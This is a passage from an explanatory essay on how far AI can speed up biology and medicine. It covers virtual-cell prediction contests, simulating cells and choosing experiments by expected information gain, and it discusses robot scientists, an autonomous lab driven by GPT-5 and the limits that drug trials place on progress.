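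Other measures also have problems. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge, based on switching off 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells. One score measured whether predictions for different genes could be told apart, and contestants found they could raise it by exaggerating their predictions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that random data, suitably transformed, sometimes scored better than the top models. Almost every entry had a higher average error than the crude baseline, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data, because networks alone had not reliably beaten the baselines.

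The other reply is that the models need more data. "Data is the bottleneck," said a founder of Tahoe Therapeutics, whose company produces such data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation that began a $500 million programme in April, says an accurate model of the cell will take orders of magnitude more data than exist today. By October the programme and its partners, including the US Department of Energy, had committed $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). These people want to replace experiments with predictions, but they are paying for a huge number of experiments first, so they seem to agree with Kelly on this problem.

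Cell models probably need more varied data rather than more cells. Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* describes a model trained on over 100 million perturbed cells, which came from only 70 kinds of cells and conditions. Measuring another million cells of the same kind makes the average response more precise without showing how a different kind of cell would respond.

### The 2026 contest and CellGemma

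The second Virtual Cell Challenge tested this. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), contestants saw six cell lines only in their undisturbed state and had to predict what would happen when particular genes were switched off. Three of the lines decided the final ranking. Contestants could train on any other data.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams started from the effects of switching off the same gene in other cells, then adjusted them. Published experiments on one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the test, and experiments on two others covered 298. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.44, using its own collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.33. They used only public data, from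 128 studies, and put much of their effort into making the results comparable.

FlowState's result supports Kelly's critics, because it shows how much two people could get out of existing data. But Illumina's lead over FlowState was five times the gap between second and seventh place. That suggests having more experiments helped, although Illumina also used a different algorithm, and one contest is not enough to separate the two effects.

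Even the best entries mostly captured what cells have in common. In Arc's analysis, predicted responses to switching off the same gene had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across different cell lines, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. The models also predicted too many changes. Switching off a gene typically had a clear effect on 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models do not yet add much beyond looking up the measurement from another cell line.

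In December 2026, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania reported better results in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million cells. The researchers subtracted the average response and trained the model to predict only what was left, which directly addresses the complaint about averages. Repeating a perturbation experiment often gives somewhat different results, so no model can match the measurements perfectly. CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal, compared with 33 percent for the average response and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similarly broad scope.

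These are the developers' own figures, and outsiders have had little time to check them, but Wang's group also tried the model on a new problem. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack tumours carrying a certain molecule, and some thyroid cancers carry too little of it. The group used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would increase the molecule, then tested candidates in the laboratory. Some worked and made the CAR T cells better at killing the cancer cells, but the effect varied between cell lines. How many experiments this saves depends on how much more often CellGemma's choices work than an expert's would.

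### Simulating a whole bacterium

Researchers can also simulate a cell's chemistry instead of learning its responses from examples. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues at Stanford published a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. It needed more than 1,900 measured quantities, such as reaction rates and amounts of molecules, which the group collected from over 900 publications. When nobody had measured a quantity in the bacterium itself, they often had to use values from other species.

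Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has since simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with an artificially reduced genome of 493 genes. In 2022 the group simulated 20 minutes of the cell's life in three dimensions, and it later extended the simulation to a full cycle of growth and division, which takes the cell a little under two hours. The simulations also relied on measurements, including the amounts of individual proteins and images showing the positions of the ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Biologists still don't know what some of the genes do, so a simulation can include those only in a rudimentary way.

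Comparing a simulation with experiments can help fill some of its gaps. In 2013 Covert's group compared its simulated *Mycoplasma* with real mutants, each missing one gene. Some mutants grew faster or slower than predicted. The group worked out which reaction rates would explain the difference and confirmed some of them in the laboratory. A better reasoner could probably infer more rates this way. But many combinations of the model's 1,900 parameters can produce the same growth rate, and a human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

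### Why proteins were easier

Protein structures made unusually good training data. They came from many laboratories, but each one is a list of atoms and their positions, so a structure from 1985 is easy to compare with one from 2015. Perturb-seq results are harder to compare because laboratories use different equipment, methods and even gene names. Data processing can remove some of these differences, as FlowState showed.

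A protein's shape is also more stable than a cell's response to losing a gene. Most proteins of known structure have much the same shape in different crystals, but the cell's response depends on the type of cell, its surroundings and how long the biologist waits before measuring. In the 2026 contest, switching off a gene typically affected 102 other genes in a line of brain tumour cells, but only 25 and 32 in the other two cell lines. The models did worst on the brain tumour cells.

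AlphaFold could also draw on evolution's record of which protein sequences work. No comparable record exists for cells. Related genomes give hints about which genes matter and which work together, but they don't show how a liver cell would respond in the hours after someone switched off a particular gene.

Finally, protein researchers had agreed on how to score predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes CASP, a competition that has run since 1994, in which contestants predict structures while other groups are still measuring them. Its results showed everyone that progress was slow for two decades, and they left little room for argument when AlphaFold 2 succeeded in 2020. Arc modelled its challenge on CASP, but after two rounds biologists are still debating the scores.

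More experiments will help with cells, but nobody can do all of them. Those 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and testing each pair in 100 cell types would take 20 billion experiments. Biologists will have to predict most of the results and choose carefully which ones to measure.

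## Choosing the next experiment: robot scientists and their successors

Biologists who can run only a few of 20 billion possible experiments need a way to tell which are worth running. Statisticians estimate this by calculating in advance how much each experiment is likely to reveal.

Suppose yeast makes an amino acid in eight steps, each turning one compound into the next, and a mutant strain can't grow because one step has failed. If a biologist feeds the mutant the product of step 4 and it grows, the failed step must be one of the first four, because the yeast can carry out the remaining steps by itself. If it doesn't grow, the failed step is one of the last four.

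The uncertainty about the fault, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possibility. Eight equally likely steps give 3 bits. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

gain = *H*(now) − Σ P(result) × *H*(after that result).

Feeding the yeast the product of step 4 leaves four suspects whether or not it grows. That is 2 bits of uncertainty, down from 3, so the gain is 1 bit. Feeding it the product of step 1 leaves one suspect if it grows, but the chance of that is only one in eight. Otherwise seven suspects remain, which is 2.81 bits. The expected gain is 3 − (⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

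| Test | How it splits the suspects | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step 4 | 4 and 4 | 1.00 bit |
| Product of step 3 | 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits |
| Product of step 1 | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits |
| Product of step 4, with a wrong result 10% of the time | 4 and 4 | 0.53 bits |

Halving the list each time finds the fault in three tests, while checking the steps one by one takes 4.4 on average. The difference grows quickly with the number of suspect steps. With 1,024 suspect steps, halving takes ten tests and checking one by one takes about 512. Under ideal conditions, then, halving gives a fiftyfold saving, about half of what *Think Twice* suggested a higher intelligence might achieve.

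Even a perfect reasoner would need those ten tests on average. A better reasoner can reduce that number only by using existing data to shorten the list before testing, or by thinking of a test with more than two possible results.

Tests also differ in price. If the product of step 4 costs $50 and the product of step 3 costs $10, testing the step 3 product gives nearly five times as much information per dollar. A biologist in a hurry might compare information per day instead, and would then choose the step 4 product if the cheaper test were too slow.

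### Searching for the best recipe

Often nobody needs to know which hypothesis is true. A manufacturer may just want the recipe that produces the most protein. A common method for such problems is Bayesian optimisation:

1. Try a few recipes that differ widely.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. For every untried recipe, it has to give a prediction and a margin of error.
3. Score the untried recipes. One popular score is the expected improvement, which is the average of max(result − best so far, 0) over the results that the model allows.
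4. Make the recipe with the highest score, add its result to the data and go back to step 2.

Suppose the best recipe so far yields 60 grams. The model predicts 62 grams for recipe A, give or take 1, and 56 grams for recipe B, give or take 10. (These margins are standard deviations of a bell curve.) Recipe A has a 98 percent chance of beating the record but would probably beat it by only a couple of grams. Recipe B has a 34 percent chance but might beat it by a lot. The expected improvement is 2.0 grams for A and 2.3 for B, so the program tries B. If B turns out badly, the margin of error for similar recipes shrinks, and the program tries A next.

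A simulation can provide some of the information more cheaply. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true values, and both follow bell curves, one run gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits about a candidate. A poor simulation with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.2 bits, and a careful measurement with a correlation of 0.99 gives 2.8. If the simulation costs $1 and the measurement $1,000, the simulation gives about 70 times as much information per dollar. But repeating the simulation produces the same answer, so it gives those 0.2 bits only once. It therefore makes sense to simulate every candidate, measure a few, and use the measurements to correct the simulation, as the Livermore group did with its fusion shots.

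### Screening ten thousand candidates

Chemists often use a simulation simply to throw out bad candidates. Suppose a chemist has 10,000 molecules, of which 100 would work, so the base rate is 1 percent. Her simulation passes 80 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. That leaves

0.80 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 80 + 495 = 575 molecules,

of which about one in seven works. She loses 20 good molecules but avoids 9,425 tests.

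Passing the screen multiplies the odds that a molecule works by 0.80/0.05 = 16, from 1:99 to about 16:99. The screen would improve most by letting through fewer bad molecules. If it passed 1 percent of them instead of 5 percent, 179 molecules would remain, and 45 percent of those would work. If it passed every good molecule but still let through 5 percent of the bad ones, 595 would remain, and 17 percent would work.

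A second simulation with the original pass rates would cut the 575 to about 89, of which 64 work, provided the two simulations make independent mistakes. If both programs leave out the same piece of chemistry, they will tend to pass the same bad molecules.

The screen helps much less if only one of the 10,000 molecules works. It leaves about 500 to test, and there is a one-in-five chance that the working molecule isn't among them. If the chemist tests all 500 and finds nothing, she can't tell whether the simulation screened out the working molecule or none of the 10,000 worked.

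Companies screen on a larger scale. Mint reports that XtalPi, a drug-discovery firm in Shenzhen, generated millions of possible molecules in its search for a stomach cancer treatment and narrowed them to hundreds before its robots tested any on lab-grown tissue. This avoided many lab tests, but because the robots tested only the remaining molecules, nobody knows how many good ones the firm discarded.

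An AI that has read the literature can also help narrow down what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two drugs himself, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs showed a benefit and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random from the five would include both 30 percent of the time.

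### When the model is wrong

A biased model leads the chemist to run the wrong experiments. Suppose the best recipe with magnesium really yields 60 grams and the best recipe with calcium yields 70. If the model predicts 80 grams for magnesium, she tries magnesium first, and a few disappointing results will correct the prediction. An underestimate can last much longer. If the model predicts 40 grams for calcium, she has no reason to make the recipe that would reveal the error. A wide margin of error would lead her to try it eventually, but a biased model's margins may well be too narrow.

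A model can also be right on average and still overestimate its top candidates. Suppose 10,000 recipes are all equally good, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 grams. The highest prediction will be about 19 grams too high, because it has the largest of the 10,000 errors.

A worse problem in the yeast example is that the real cause may not be on the biologist's list. Suppose all eight steps work, and the mutant can't grow because it lacks a vitamin. The biologist feeds it the product of step 4, then of step 6, then of step 7, and it never grows. She wrongly concludes that step 8 has failed, even though all three tests worked perfectly.

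She could discover the mistake by feeding the yeast the finished amino acid. If any of the eight steps had failed, this would make the yeast grow. But since all eight hypotheses predict growth, the test's expected information gain is zero, and a program that maximises expected information gain will never run it.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for causes that aren't on the list. If the biologist initially gives "something else" a probability of 10 percent and expects none of the compounds to help in that case, its probability rises to 47 percent after the three failures. Feeding the yeast the amino acid then becomes an informative test, expected to yield almost 1 bit of information.

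The chemist needs a similar check on her screen. She could test a random 50 of the 9,425 rejected molecules. If the simulation works as she believes, only 20 of the rejected molecules are good, and she will most likely find none. But if it wrongly rejects a whole class of molecules, so that 1,000 of the rejected ones are good, she will find about five. A small random sample can reveal a serious bias, though it will usually miss a slight one.

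### The Robot Scientist

Ross King and his colleagues built a machine that chose its own experiments in this way. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes how it tackled a real version of the yeast problem. Each yeast strain lacked a gene for making certain amino acids, and the software had to work out which chemical step the missing gene controlled.

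According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains and nine compounds to feed them. It could give a strain one compound or two, which makes 45 combinations per strain and 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the researchers allowed it five rounds, or about ten days.

In each round, the software used every remaining hypothesis to predict the result of every available test. It then estimated the total cost of finding the correct hypothesis if it ran each test next, and picked the test with the lowest estimate. The robot mixed the ingredients, grew the yeast and measured its growth, and the software discarded the hypotheses that didn't fit the result.

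King and colleagues found that following this rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. They also found it "competitive with human performance".

The hundredfold saving depends heavily on the price list. One of the nine compounds, phosphoenolpyruvate, cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, and it appears in about one in five randomly chosen pairs. If the price of a pair is the sum of the prices of its two compounds, excluding phosphoenolpyruvate would have made random tests about eight times cheaper on average. The threefold saving over choosing the cheapest test is therefore a better measure of what the reasoning added.

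It was also an unusually favourable problem. Biologists already knew the pathway, so King's group could give the software a nearly complete list of possible answers. Even so, the software narrowed the answer to a single step for only three of the eight genes. For the other five, two to four steps remained possible because the compounds needed to tell them apart weren't available.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the robot scientist Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming and testing hypotheses. He says its successor, Eve, which looked for promising drugs, established the design of today's closed-loop laboratories. King built both machines, so he isn't a neutral judge of their place in history. Adam chose between competing explanations, as in the yeast example, while Eve mostly searched for good candidates, as in Bayesian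 optimisation. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of laboratory need different tests of success.

### New hypotheses about yeast

King also worked on a newer closed-loop study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), published in a Royal Society journal. In this study, the software had to propose hypotheses that nobody yet knew to be true or false.

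The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* explains how the AI worked. The researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, and a logic program searched them for rules. Combining the rules with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of these amino acids. A language model then designed the experiments and wrote instructions for the robots, which grew the yeast under various kinds of chemical stress.

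Several predictions failed. Arginine, for example, did not protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid in the way the software had predicted. Still, a statistical model applied to the measurements from the glutamate experiment identified aminoadipate, a compound that yeast makes while producing lysine, as a possible explanation for resistance to the acid. In a new experiment, adding aminoadipate improved the growth of yeast exposed to formic acid by about 7 percent per millimolar (a unit of concentration). The researchers say nobody had shown this before.

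The system also avoided at least one experiment by looking up old results. It proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid. An earlier experiment had used proline as a control, so the database already held the relevant measurements. These contradicted the hypothesis, so the software moved it down the list.

People still set the scope and the safety limits, carried plates between machines and refilled supplies. It isn't clear how much the software improved the choice of experiments. To find out, researchers could compare how often its picks succeed with how often an experienced yeast biologist's picks and random picks succeed, all drawn from the same 1,933 hypotheses. Without such a comparison, the aminoadipate result shows that the loop can produce a discovery, but not that it needs fewer experiments than a person would.

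### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger search. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break bacteria open and keep the contents, called the lysate. They add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the recipes. A program checked that the laboratory could carry them out, robots mixed them in plates with 384 tiny wells, and the results went back to GPT-5. The protein glows green, so the robots could use each well's brightness to measure how much protein it contained. The laboratory tested nearly 30,000 recipes in six rounds over six months.

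The best new recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, published by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. The new recipe also produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

That 40 percent saving partly reflects choices made by Ginkgo's staff, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 chose. The staff wrote the robots' protocols, and their standard reaction used less lysate and less DNA than Olsen's recipe, in which those two ingredients made up more than 90 percent of the cost. Based on Smith and colleagues' figures, the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and lysate and DNA accounted for about $330 of that $393 drop.

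GPT-5's recipes may have helped produce more protein from less lysate. However, after the third round the staff also switched to a different piece of DNA and improved how they prepared the lysate. For the next round they gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper. The results improved sharply, but because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

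A fairer test would give the same plates, lysate and DNA to GPT-5, a Bayesian optimisation program and a random search. Olsen's published figure can't replace such a comparison, because it came from a different laboratory that used a different lysate.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5's background knowledge helped. Before it received Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made Olsen's recipe cheap, including ribose and certain building blocks of RNA. It had reasoned that the usual building blocks were expensive and that the mixture might make them from cheaper ones. A blind search over the existing ingredients couldn't have found some of the useful ones, because they weren't on the list until GPT-5 proposed them.

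But choosing between designs before testing them proved hard. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored GPT-5's designs in the role of a senior scientist. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and results kept improving in later rounds when the team picked designs at random. GPT-5 also made a few mistakes that a chemist would have spotted at once. A unit conversion error left one plate with only two kinds of sugar besides the standard ingredients, and it made no protein.

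The plates were a cheaper substitute for testing in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The final figure of $422 comes from the tubes. Of the six best recipes, the one that produced the most protein in the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the one that produced the least in the plates tied for first. Six recipes are too few to show how well plate results predict tube results, and the plate measurements were noisy. Still, the team may well have discarded recipes that would have done very well in a tube.

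OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration". Robots greatly increased throughput, but a reaction still took about 20 hours, and the laboratory completed only six rounds in half a year. Each round had thousands of wells, so GPT-5 also had little need to be selective about what it tested. The Robot Scientist's five rounds were a harder test of the ability to choose experiments, though the scientific problem was much easier.

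### More ideas than anyone can test

Most experiments are harder to automate than mixing liquids. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can mostly do "some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories also need people, and their output needs checking. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that Berkeley's A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that students log in at night to fix jams and *Nature* has corrected the laboratory's 2023 paper.

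Meanwhile, AI has made hypotheses easier to generate. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

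These are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Hall also reports that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a year, and AI increases its supply from 60 ideas a year to 300, of which one in ten is right. If the laboratory picks ideas at random, it will make about five discoveries a year, the same as before. If it can screen them as well as the chemist's simulation screened molecules, it will make about 24, because it has five times as many good ideas to choose from.

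That calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones. If only 1 percent of the 240 new ideas are right, even a laboratory with a good screen makes about seven discoveries a year, compared with six if it screens only the original 60. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering.

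He is optimistic that AI can help rank the backlog, but points out that somebody has to decide what to rank it by. They may have to choose between an easy test of a minor idea and an expensive test of an uncertain but important one. Gamble also reports that about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Such projects succeed more often, but people tend to learn less from each success. If researchers are already 95 percent sure how a yes-or-no experiment will turn out, they can expect to gain at most 0.29 bits of information from it.

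## Medicine: progress when trials take years

A yeast experiment gives an answer within days, but a drug trial may take years, and doctors can't rely on a new treatment until it has been tested in one. Kelly argues in his essay on The Technium that thinking alone cannot cure cancer or prolong life. Yet one of the boldest forecasts about AI and science concerns medicine, and it comes from someone who accepts much of Kelly's argument.

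### Amodei's forecast

Before he ran Anthropic, Dario Amodei worked as a biologist. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses it could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That progress might eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan.

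He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

1. The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
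4. People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
5. Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects AI to find ways round some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on animals. Besides analysing data, the AI he describes would direct robots and people in laboratories and invent new methods.

His case for a tenfold gain depends on those methods. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the projects were small, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so an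 AI could work on those at the same time.

CRISPR is his main example. Biologists had known about these repeated sequences in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. Slow thinking explains only part of the delay. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and others noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see the match only because databases by then held enough viral sequences. Confirming that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses took an experiment in 2007, and finding all the parts of the editing tool took more experiments. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023, eleven years after the tool appeared.

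Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a hundredfold gain, because 100 years of progress in one year would require too many animal experiments and new instruments to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is also at least a hundredfold gain. The two views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay. If the necessary rounds of experiments take five years, no project can finish sooner, but a great many could finish in the fifth year.

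Some of his extrapolations are loose. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and says this pace would eliminate most cancer in the 21st century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87 percent in 100 years, and the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years.

### Too fast or too slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI. Narayanan's examples of these limits include safety, changes within organisations, and laws and norms.

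In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, and Narayanan discuss the idea that an AI that has to learn from its failures in real conditions must wait for those failures, and that people may not want to be its test subjects. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* applies a similar argument to drugs. London has a housing crisis even though builders have known how to build homes for centuries. Likewise, an AI may design a better molecule, but the molecule still has to get through the institutions that test it on people.

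Amodei replies to part of this. He thinks medicine is unusual because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist. If so, medicine may avoid the long delay that other technologies face between invention and use, but this doesn't shorten the years of testing before approval.

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, one reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably improve itself, but that the other limits will keep the effect small. Another reader asked how he could be confident that nobody can get round those limits, since AI would put far more thought into them than our whole civilization has.

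A commenter in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, another LessWrong discussion, went further and argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle an experiment only saves computation. Others replied that someone who knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. The first commenter agreed that an AI couldn't practically solve biology by simulating bodies atom by atom, but doubted that it would need nearly as many experiments as people do.

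That may well be true, but nobody in these discussions estimates how many it would need. For medicine, the most important number is how many rounds of human testing must be done one after another.

### If thinking took no time

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, with 4 years of thinking and design and 8 years of testing. Thinking and design take a third of the time, so if AI makes them ten times faster, the speed-up formula from the first section gives 1 / (2/3 + 1/30) ≈ 1.4 for the whole programme. If they took no time, the programme would still be only 1.5 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting testing from 8 years to at most 1.2.

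However, the formula describes latency, the time one programme takes, and leaves out whether the drug works. Throughput also depends on the success rate:

working drugs per year = (programmes under way / years per programme) × success rate.

If companies have 120 programmes under way at any time and 10 percent succeed, the numbers are:

| | Years per programme | Success rate | Working drugs per year |
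|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 10% | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 8 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Better choice of drugs | 12 | 50% | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 50% | 7.5 |

Raising the success rate from 10 to 50 percent produces five times as many working drugs per trial, although no trial gets shorter. (Real programmes that fail usually end early, but the table does not include this.) With some additional programmes, a tenfold gain in throughput seems possible. But a drug that an AI designs on its first day would still take 8 years to reach patients, so all the AI-designed drugs available at the end of Amodei's ten years would have been designed in the first two.

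Better choices can also shorten the wait for a cure if researchers have to try one drug after another. At a 10 percent success rate they need ten attempts on average, or 80 years of testing, compared with two attempts, or 16 years, at 50 percent. Testing ten drugs at once would avoid most of that wait, but only if the researchers already had ten good candidates and didn't need the result from one to come up with the next.

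### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

An industry analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that about 8 percent of drugs that entered human testing won approval. About 52 percent passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and 29 percent of those passed phase 2, where researchers look for the first signs that a drug works. Of the drugs that passed phase 2, 58 percent passed the large trials of phase 3, and regulators approved 91 percent of the drugs that companies then submitted.

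Existing data can improve these odds. Some people are born with a variant that disables a particular gene, which is a little like taking a drug against that gene all their lives. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans with a disabled copy of the gene *PCSK9* had 88 percent less coronary heart disease over 15 years. Drugs that block the gene's protein reached the market in 2015. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trials to approval. But such support exists for only some diseases, and a variant that acts from birth may not have the same effect as a drug started at 60.

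Evidence about AI-designed drugs is thinner. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trials completed by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs discovered with the help of AI succeeded, which is clearly better than usual. In phase 2, 4 of 10 did. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so AI may or may not have made the drugs more effective. If both rates held and later phases stayed the same, the overall success rate would be about

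0.875 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 18 percent.

That would more than double the usual rate but would still be far from 50 percent. The count also includes different kinds of "AI-discovered" drugs, such as old drugs for which software found a new use. Reliable success rates for drugs designed in 2026 won't exist until the early 2030s, because their trials will take that long.

The best-known individual case is rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company's software searched existing data for a protein to target and picked an enzyme called TNIK. Other software then designed a molecule to block it. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to selecting a candidate for further testing.

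In June 2025, Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the results of a phase 2a trial, a small, early type of phase 2 trial, in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. On average, it rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

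This is encouraging, especially since AI chose both the target and the molecule. But the researchers' uncertainty ranges for the two groups imply that the true difference could be anything from about −10 to +250 millilitres. Side effects were somewhat more common at the highest dose than on placebo, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A 12-week trial also can't show whether the drug helps people live longer.

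Another company, Recursion, shows why caution is sensible. In 2024 it reported a promising trend in brain scans from a small trial of REC-994, an old compound for which its AI platform had found a new use. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

If Insilico cut four years of design to one and a half, a 12-year programme would take 9.5 years, about 1.3 times as fast. The larger benefit would come from a better success rate, but one promising trial is very little evidence of that.

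### Ways to shorten the testing

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal spread between patients. If the effect is 0.2 times the spread, each group needs 400 patients. If it is 0.8 times the spread, 25 are enough. A much better drug would therefore allow much smaller trials, which are quicker to fill. But safety still requires large numbers. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. And if the outcome takes five years to appear, a small trial takes five years too.

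When an outcome takes years, researchers can measure an early marker, something that changes sooner and predicts the outcome. HIV researchers learned in the 1990s that the amount of virus in the blood predicts who will fall ill, so they could judge a treatment within months. But a marker can predict an outcome without controlling it. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. Researchers could check whether suppressing the irregular heartbeats saved lives only by counting deaths. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

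Researchers can also test several drugs in parallel. Five separate trials with 100 patients per group need 1,000 patients, but a single trial in which all five drugs share one placebo group needs 600. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested several treatments for hospitalised COVID patients this way. Within about 100 days it found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives and that hydroxychloroquine didn't. Testing drugs in parallel doesn't shorten any single test, and the tests compete for patients, which is a serious problem with rare diseases.

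Simulated patients could replace some real ones. A model trained on past trials can predict how each participant would fare without treatment. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real outcomes, researchers need about 1 − ρ² times as many patients as they would without the model. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. Researchers sometimes use records of past patients instead of a placebo group, but those patients may have been sicker or had worse care.

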